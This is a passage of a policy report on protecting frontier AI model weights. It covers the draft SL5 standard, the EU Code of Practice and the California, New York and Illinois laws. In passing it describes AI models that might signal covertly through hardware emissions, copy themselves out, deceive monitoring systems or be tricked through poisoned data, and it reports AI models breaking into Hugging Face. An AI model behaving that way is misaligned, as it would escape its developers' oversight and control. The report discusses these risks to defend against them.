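It might be sensible for the developer to recalculate the limit every month and after any change to the network. It should also do so when it adds a smaller model, when someone publishes a better compression method, or when the service starts to send images or sound.

Some transfers will always be too large for the daily limit. At 2.1 gigabytes a day, sending the finished 2-terabyte model to a cloud partner would take more than two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues require such transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. A developer aiming for a lower security level might instead open a temporary network route under its two-approval rule for releasing weights. The approval should specify one destination, one signed, encrypted file and the file's exact size, and it should expire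 when the transfer ends. The decryption key should travel separately.

Smaller exceptions are easier to approve carelessly. If an engineer asks to send out 50 gigabytes of debugging data, that is 80% of the size of the compressed model, and an approver can't tell from the size whether the file contains weights. Someone should inspect the data inside the boundary or reduce it before it leaves. The developer should also keep a running total of all exceptions, since ten requests for 6 gigabytes add up to nearly a whole model. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them as part of its remaining work.

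## Planning for state-level attackers with the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June 2026 without changing the version number. The hardware cap on outbound data is one of its 43 controls. The others cover networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers, and together they would change daily work at an AI company far more than the cap would.

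### The authors and the attacker they have in mind

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as one of the institute's projects. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a May talk, put the group at about 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. The authors thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, among others, but caution that this does not imply endorsement of the contents.

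The draft SL5 standard is designed to stop attackers in OC5, RAND's strongest class, who have about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It expects its main user to be a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep that model on a network with no route to the internet. The design doesn't support a public chatbot. A company that also sold access to the protected model would need a second copy outside that network, and a thief would target that copy instead.

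The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work at SL5 today. Six months is enough to write an access policy, but not to build a shielded data centre or get a new security feature designed into a chip. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that a company has to start years ahead.

### An overlay on top of Impact Level 6

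Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls because high-security organisations already use it, and because an overlay shows only what is new. For each control, they reprint NIST's text, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. One of the 43 controls, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes instead from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

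The overlay is partial, so a developer that met all 43 controls would still be well short of SL5. It has no controls from SP 800-53's families on audit logs or incident response, for example. Most of the missing controls are meant to come from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US defence department's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 combines four sets of requirements:

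1. FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the government's general cloud programme.
2. CNSSI 1253, the rules for choosing SP 800-53 controls for national security systems.
3. An overlay for classified information.
4. FedRAMP+, a further set of additions.

If two of them conflict, the one later in the list takes precedence. The catalogue for SL5 starts from IL6 but changes some selections and adds new controls. Thiergart and colleagues have promised a full mapping from IL6 to SL5 in a future revision. Until then, developers have to work out for themselves which IL6 controls make sense for a company that holds no government secrets.

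### What the draft adds to each control

| Part of the design | Main SP 800-53 controls | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | SC-7, boundary protection | No connection to any outside network |
| Weight enclaves | SC-7(21), isolating components; SC-32, partitioning | Every system that reads the weights sits in a separate zone inside one building |
| Signed code | CM-7(5), authorised software; SI-7(15), code authentication | Only tested and signed programs run in an enclave; no interactive coding |
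| Links between sites | SC-8(1), encryption; SC-29, diversity | At least two encryptors from different makers, one after the other |
| Shielded rooms | PE-3(8), entrance vestibules; PE-19(1), emissions; SC-15(3), devices in secure areas | Interlocking doors at every entrance, radio shielding, no wireless devices, cameras or microphones |
| Accelerators | SC-49, hardware separation; IA-3, device identity | The chip can deny its host access to memory, and proves its identity without the host's help |
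| Staff | PS-2, position risk; PS-3, screening; PS-6, access agreements | Five sensitivity levels |
| Approvals | AC-3(2), dual authorization | At least one approver for any operation on weights must hold the highest level |
| Suppliers | SR-5(2), assessment; SR-10, inspection | Tests on a sample of chips before acceptance; physical inspection of critical parts |

The SL5 network can cover several sites, including ordinary research offices in a city. It contains weight enclaves for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings. Each enclave stays in a single building, and no direct network connection may join two of them. Data too large for the outbound cap travels on encrypted drives. These rules seriously restrict companies that want to train one model across several data centres, because the machines normally exchange results after every training step. The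 draft standard suggests exchanging them once a day by courier, but calls the idea speculative.

Requiring a signature keeps out unknown programs, but an intruder may be able to misuse approved ones. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block of memory to the host as output. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls the host could run the first on the weights and the second on the copy. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could refuse any unapproved sequence of operations, or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those leak nothing, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether either method works for everyday training and research.

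SP 800-53 has no equivalent for most of the construction rules, so the draft SL5 standard borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive material. All hardware on the SL5 network, and every desk from which someone can access that network, must be in a *Red Zone*, a sealed enclosure with shielding against radio leaks, filtered power, soundproofing, motion sensors and no windows unless safety rules require them. Racks that process the weights need further shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft requires this partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

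A developer worried only about the theft of weights and keys can leave out some of these rules. Soundproofing, for example, matters more to a company that also wants to protect its ideas, because a researcher can give away a training method in one conversation, while two terabytes of weights are too much data to leak through speech. RAND points out that such insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. An air gap can't stop a researcher from taking them to a competitor.

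**Links.** Two encryptors in series keep the link protected if one company's product has a flaw. Each encryptor's cryptographic module must meet at least level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such modules. The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings. Read literally, though, the requirement would also apply when a researcher in San Francisco queries a model in an enclave in another state, and installing conduit over that distance is impractical. The draft's summary mentions the conduit only for nearby connections, so a later revision should make that limit explicit.

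**Accelerators.** The draft goes further than the confidential computing that developers can buy today. Data passes through the host machine encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the data and runs the calculation. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by contrast, this separation depends on protected hardware in the main processor. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can work without that hardware.

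These features have to be in the design before a chip is manufactured, so a developer has to negotiate with the chipmaker years before delivery. The developer also has to trust the chipmaker a great deal, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that the chipmaker has signed. A state that obtained the chipmaker's signing key could replace the firmware that every other protection in the chip depends on.

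The draft standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

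The draft's escort rule could make this system unworkable. Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without a continuous escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But every desk on the network is in a Red Zone. A company with 400 researchers might clear 40 of them as custodians. If each custodian can escort four people at a time, the other 360 would need 90 escorts, more than twice as many as the company has. The alternative is to clear nearly everyone to the highest level, which defeats the purpose of having five levels. A company could avoid this by creating separate clearances for entering the room and for handling the weights, but the draft does not include that distinction.

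The draft's guidance on suppliers is its thinnest. For ten of the 43 controls, the added guidance is mainly an instruction to apply SP 800-161. The clearest new requirement is to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Sampling can show that a feature works, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If someone has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before first use would help more.

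### One experiment, start to finish

A hypothetical researcher thinks a new fine-tuning method will make the company's best model better at chemistry. She holds SenL-5, so she can enter the Red Zone without an escort, but a second authorised person must also be present. The times in this example are invented because the draft gives no estimates.

| Step | Ordinary cluster | SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
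| Bring in a public dataset and a code library | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Try the method on a small model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Get the code approved for the protected model | None needed | 1 day |
| First run, which fails because of a bug | 1 day | 1 day |
| Fix the bug | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Second run | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | About 3 days | 7 days |

The dataset takes two days because all outside data waits in a separate staging area until a scanner has checked it, and in this example a person also has to review some files that the scanner flags. The trial on a small model is as quick as before. Outside the enclaves, the draft allows people to run code that has not been fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges.

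A researcher working with the protected model can't run code line by line in the enclave, as she would elsewhere. She has to submit a finished program, which the company tests and signs. When it fails, she has to work out why from whatever the program recorded, then submit the corrected version for another day of testing, even if she changed only one line.

She also has to plan her measurements in advance. If the run produces 50 gigabytes of data about the model's internal workings, and the enclave may send out 2.1 gigabytes a day, exporting the data would take 24 days, so her program has to reduce the results to a few megabytes inside the enclave. If she later wants a number the program didn't calculate, she has to write and submit another one.

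Some of this delay is avoidable. A second experiment on the same data would take five days instead of seven. The company could also sign a general fine-tuning program once and let researchers change its settings without a new signature, though a program flexible enough for most experiments gives an intruder more to exploit.

The delays would matter more if AI models did the research. A model that proposes 500 experiments a day would overwhelm human reviewers. The proposed solution is to keep the protected model in its enclave, have it send out short plans, and let less capable models in the wider network write and run the code. This works for experiments on small models, but changes to the protected model would still have to wait for testing and signing.

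### Three questions the authors leave open

The draft SL5 standard describes its five vetting levels as the strongest feasible substitute for government clearances, but expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough. It also leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens and how much employee monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws permit. Dual authorization is partly a response to these limits.

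The second question is whether anyone can detect hostile content in incoming data. An attacker might plant documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, or write code comments that trick an AI reviewer into approving a flaw. The draft treats such material as malicious code under control SI-3 and requires scanning text, images, audio, video and code, but it says the best available methods are not sufficient against sophisticated attackers.

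A rough calculation shows why human review can't make up for the scanner's errors. If a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion documents, a million harmless ones need checking. At a minute each, that is a year's work for about eight people. If the scanner catches 95% of 1,000 planted documents, it also misses 50. The draft lets reviewers check a sample of the flagged material instead of all of it. It also has developers record which version of the scanner checked each item, so that they can rescan old data when the tools improve. Rescanning helps only if the developer can remove a bad document's effects from a model already trained on it.

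The third question is whether even several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance link against a state. The question became harder to answer on 2 December 2026, when the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. Adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later, so data sent today may be readable within a few years. Buying encryptors from two manufacturers protects against one company's mistakes, but if both devices use the same algorithm, a single breakthrough defeats both. A developer that sends weights or research between sites should choose two different algorithms, at least one of them designed to resist quantum computers.

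The draft standard's fallback is to move more data on physical media, which would limit or rule out training across distant sites. A developer planning its next data centres needs to know soon whether it will be able to train across sites, because the answer affects whether it should buy one very large site or five smaller ones.

### Whether anyone can build it in time

No company has reached SL5, and the draft standard says it is uncertain whether accelerators with the required features will be on sale in time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that reaching the level could take five years of research and development and a massive investment. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Anthropic considers automation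 on that scale plausible as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target.

However quickly a developer can build a secure facility, activating SL5 also won't recover copies of a model that have already been stolen. If a developer trains a model on an ordinary network, discovers that it is dangerous and then takes six months to activate SL5, a state has had the whole training run and those six months to steal it. Preparation is most useful if the developer activates SL5 before training the model it is worried about, which means acting on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

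Adoption has barely begun. MATS, a research training programme in which Thiergart takes part, says her group is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Anthropic is testing a similar idea in its trials of isolated environments, but without most of the physical security. Neither experiment commits a company to the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic are still at SL3 at best. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August risk report that no frontier developer has good enough security against state attackers.

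The best available cost estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who worked on RAND's original report. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars. The essay doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips, power and buildings that a large data centre needs anyway, so the extra cost of SL5 could be a small part of that sum or most of it. The draft standard gives no cost figures. No one has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow developers down, which may well be what they fear most.

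### The case for government help

Nevo argues that companies will not pay for this level of protection on their own, because they fear falling behind competitors and would bear only part of the harm from an attack. In Nevo's example, a foreign state could plant hidden access in an American model for use in a war, and the developer's profits would be unaffected until the war began.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly calls the security of frontier developers a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. But Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Much of what separates these companies from SL3 is indeed ordinary security work that needs no government facility.

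At SL5, there are some things that a company can't buy at any price:

| Need | What a company can do alone | What the government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Disclosure forms, interviews and lawful private records | Screening designed with its own vetting agency, and changes to employment law |
| Encryptors | Devices that meet the public FIPS standard | NSA-certified devices, which only the government and its contractors can use |
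| Chips | Lists of approved suppliers | Trusted factories and anti-tamper technology it has so far been reluctant to share |
| Approval of secure rooms | Its own security chief certifies them | An outside accreditor |
| Testing | Commercial penetration testers | Quarterly attacks by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using unpublished software flaws |

The row on secure rooms deserves more attention than the draft gives it. A security chief who refuses to certify a new building may delay the company's most important model, and the chief answers to the executives who want that model finished. The draft lists this conflict among its open questions. A developer could reduce it cheaply, without waiting for the government, by giving the decision to an outside firm with experience of intelligence facilities.

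Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year programme. The defence or energy department would first build small prototypes that can run models but not train them. These could serve government customers and house a model that turns out to be critical only after it has been trained. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners the way the energy department runs its national laboratories.

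Owning the building would give the government some power over who may use the model inside it, and a future administration could use that power against competitors or critics. Clearance rules might exclude many foreign researchers. Using a few shared facilities would also make each one a much more valuable target for a hostile state. According to the forum post, government involvement is probably necessary but carries risks.

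These objections apply much less to the smaller forms of help. An agency can test a company's defences, share warnings about spies or help design a screening process without holding the weights. Nevo thinks each is worth doing even if the larger programme never happens. They would also help developers that are still trying to reach SL3 or SL4. The prototypes are a reasonable next step, because a few months of real research inside one would show how much SL5 slows the work before anyone commits tens of billions of dollars to it.

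## Meeting legal duties to secure weights

No law requires a developer to reach SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale. The European Union requires "adequate" security for the most capable models. California requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly independent audit in 2028. Congress has not imposed a general duty to secure weights. A developer that sells one model everywhere has to satisfy all these rules. The rules differ most on whether the developer must report a theft.

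### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

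Article 55 does not define "adequate". Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on weights.

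Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### What the Code requires for weights

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, starts by requiring each signatory to write a *Security Goal* that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects. Most voluntary standards don't specify which attackers to defend against.

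The glossary describes the non-state group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This description almost exactly matches RAND's outside attacker in OC3. The Code therefore sets a minimum close to SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic may not quite meet.

The Code defines insiders broadly, including senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that copy themselves out. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so on a plain reading Anthropic needs more than ASL-3 to meet the Code it signed. The Code doesn't mention foreign governments by name, but a company that warns investors or the public about state hackers would struggle to argue that it does not expect them.

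An appendix then lists security objectives, each with a default measure. These matter most for weights:

| Objective | Default measure | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations | How often to check it |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts | How fast someone must respond |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security; keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
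| Protect temporary copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not persist | Little |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing with attestation | When it is "appropriate" |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorization and multifactor authentication, with a check at least every six months | Who needs access |
| Reduce exfiltration through interfaces | Hardening, for example by limiting the rate of output | The rate |
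| Keep hostile people from getting access | Background checks on employees and contractors | How deep the checks go |
| Stop models from copying themselves out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines | How strong the isolation is |

Some of these rules are firmer than anything in the AICM or NIST's AI profile. For instance, the rule on temporary copies would prohibit training software from leaving unencrypted checkpoints on server drives, which a technician might later remove. But the list doesn't require two people to approve a transfer of weights or set a fixed cap on outbound data. Outside security reviews are a default only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company initially judges for itself.

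### Equivalent measures and exemptions

A signatory may replace any default measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer could keep its keys in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device, instead of a Trusted Platform Module. This protects the keys at least as well, so the developer only needs to explain the choice.

A developer that used locked racks instead of confidential computing would have a weaker case, because the objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use. Locks may stop a technician, but not an intruder who has taken over the server remotely. The developer could still argue that confidential computing was not "appropriate" for its systems, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

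The developer makes these arguments in a *Model Report*, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures and any substitutes. It also explains how far they match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the only example the Code gives. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office can therefore see much more than the public, which gets at most a summary without the sensitive details.

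The duty to protect a model lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so withdrawing a model from sale does not end the duty. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But a model can be worse at most tasks and better at one dangerous task, such as designing toxins, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two such models. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if the public model were at least as good at every dangerous task the developer had tested.

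### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

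The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as less simple than their title suggests. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is a serious threat to a developer's business, but it would not remove stolen copies of the model.

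Judging whether a company's security is adequate takes skilled people, and the EU has few. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the chapter, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

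The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

### Three state laws with nearly the same wording

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

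All three laws cover *frontier developers*, companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The duty concerning weights applies only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A company with a dangerous model and $100 million in revenue therefore has no duty under these laws to describe how it protects the weights.

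A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among other subjects, how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" this. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this, which gives a regulator slightly better grounds to reject a vague answer.

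None of the three laws defines "unreleased". Weights that a company keeps private probably count as unreleased, even if millions of people use the model through a chatbot. The laws use a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and a company can deploy a model without sharing its weights. A security lead should assume that the duty lasts until the weights are public.

The laws also set no minimum level of security. They require a developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but they don't name any. They work by making a company's own promises binding. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every transfer of weights, then lets an engineer copy a checkpoint with one approval, it has broken the law even if nobody stole anything. Similarly, a voluntary control from SP 800-53 becomes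 an enforceable duty when a developer writes it into its framework.

This arrangement rewards vague promises, which are much harder to break than rules with numbers. A company can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are small for a large developer. In the earlier example, SL4 cost an extra $400 million, but a company that promised SL4 and never built it would risk up to $1 million per violation in California.

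### When a theft is reportable

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this clause until the theft led to death or injury.

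The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to disclose unauthorised access to weights as a safety incident (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The final law replaced this stricter definition with California's.

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 also has a broader definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not add to what companies have to report. An engineer who works on such incidents and learns that her employer has hidden a theft can still go to the attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

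Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A company below the revenue threshold that conceals a fatal incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Where the laws do require a report, the deadlines differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. Illinois also allows 72 hours. All three states require a warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

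The reports are exempt from public-records requests and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, so the public may never learn which company lost its weights. The summaries will start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but the final law dropped them. Those audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

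The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and make no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

The Illinois audit covers whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. For weights, this means checking that the company does what it promised in its framework. A company that fully follows a weak framework could therefore get a clean audit, and the law would not require it to improve the framework.

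The EU and state rules compare as follows:

| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must secure weights | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Duty | "Adequate" security; signatories name attackers and meet listed objectives | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a detailed framework | Publish and follow a framework; yearly audit |
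| Standard | International standards and guidance such as RAND's report | National and international standards, none named | Same | Same |
| Report a theft that injures nobody? | Yes, for signatories, within five days | Not under the weights clause | Not under the weights clause | Not under the weights clause |
| Report a theft that leads to injury | Within 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
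| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard because developers of advanced models operate across the country. A company can write one framework to New York's level of detail and use the 72-hour deadline nationwide.

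### US federal rules

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the defence department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights. The framework must address insiders, tampering and theft, and build on existing rules such as the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. Its standards bind only companies that sell AI to the department. The act set 16 June 2026 as the deadline for a progress report to Congress.

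In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It did not cover published weights. A company could send controlled weights to some countries without applying for a licence, but only if it met security conditions for storing them. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule would have required protections for copies in foreign data centres, which a developer may find hard to supervise.

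The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. But if a large developer copies a commitment from the accord into its published framework, California can fine the company for not keeping it.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none was law on 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They would affect weight security in different ways:

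- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not give developers a minimum level of security to meet.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A thief can steal a valuable checkpoint months earlier.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice poor security before a release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this does not clearly cover harm that a thief causes on purpose.

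### One theft and the reports it triggers

In a hypothetical case, a large developer has signed the EU Code and sells its best model in Europe and all three states. On 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder copied the weights from a cloud partner's server ten days earlier. Nobody knows who did it, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

The Code requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and lists the exfiltration of weights as an example. The developer therefore has until 6 March to tell the AI Office what happened and what it is doing about it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, even if the thief still has the weights.

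The developer does not have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois under their clauses on model weights, because the theft has not injured anyone. A listed company would still have to consider whether it needs to tell its investors.

On 10 June, police inform the developer that someone used the stolen model to make a toxin, which put three people in hospital. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury:

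| Event | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: theft discovered | Report by 6 March | None | None | None |
| 10 June: link to three injuries discovered | Report by 25 June | Report by 25 June | Report by 13 June | Report by 13 June |
| 10 June: another attack seems imminent | No separate 24-hour rule | Warn an authority by 11 June | Warn an authority by 11 June | Warn an authority by 11 June |

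The states hear about the theft more than three months after the EU, too late for a warning to help the first victims. They might never have heard if the police hadn't happened to find the link. A stolen copy sends no logs to its developer, so the company usually can't tell whether an attacker used its model, another company's or none. Tying the duty to an injury therefore makes it depend on evidence that the company usually can't collect after a theft.

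The states might require a report even without an injury if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the company's monitoring systems, because a separate clause covers models that use deception to get around their developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If the developer had not signed the Code, the five-day deadline would not apply to it directly, but it would still have to report serious incidents under Article 55. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death or serious damage to property, so the developer could argue that a theft without known harm does not count.

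### Flexible duties or prescribed controls

Legislators have mostly chosen flexible duties, for good reasons. Exact requirements go out of date quickly. If a law capped outbound data on the assumption that thieves can compress weights tenfold, a better compression method would make the cap too loose, and amending the law could take years. One cap also can't suit every system, because a cap that works for a research cluster would shut down a public chatbot. Finally, a company that has to meet a fixed list of requirements may stop once it has met them, even if attackers have changed their methods.

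Prescribed controls are easier to enforce, though. An inspector can check in a day whether a company keeps a register of its weights, but deciding whether its defences are adequate against a particular attacker could take a team of specialists months, and the AI Office has to do this for several companies at once. Firm rules would also address Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since every competitor would face the same requirement. Under the state laws, by contrast, the company with the most detailed promises takes on the most legal risk.

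The Code combines the two approaches better than the state laws do. It specifies the minimum attacker to defend against, sets objectives, and gives a default measure for each, which a company can replace if it explains why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what other countries expect of developers. The Code's list of measures would be stronger if it added approval by two people before weights leave approved servers, and a limit on outbound data that each developer calculates for itself and justifies to the regulator in confidence. Neither addition would force companies to use the same limit or the same technology.

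The argument for flexibility is much weaker for reporting, because a deadline for disclosing a theft does not become obsolete when compression improves or chips change. States do have a reason to avoid a very broad rule. An engineer who opens the wrong folder has technically gained unauthorised access, and thousands of such reports would make the important ones hard to find. States could avoid this by requiring a report whenever someone copies all or a substantial part of a model's weights without permission, whether or not anyone has been hurt. New York may not need a new law to do this, since the RAISE Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements.

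## Judging whether the controls work

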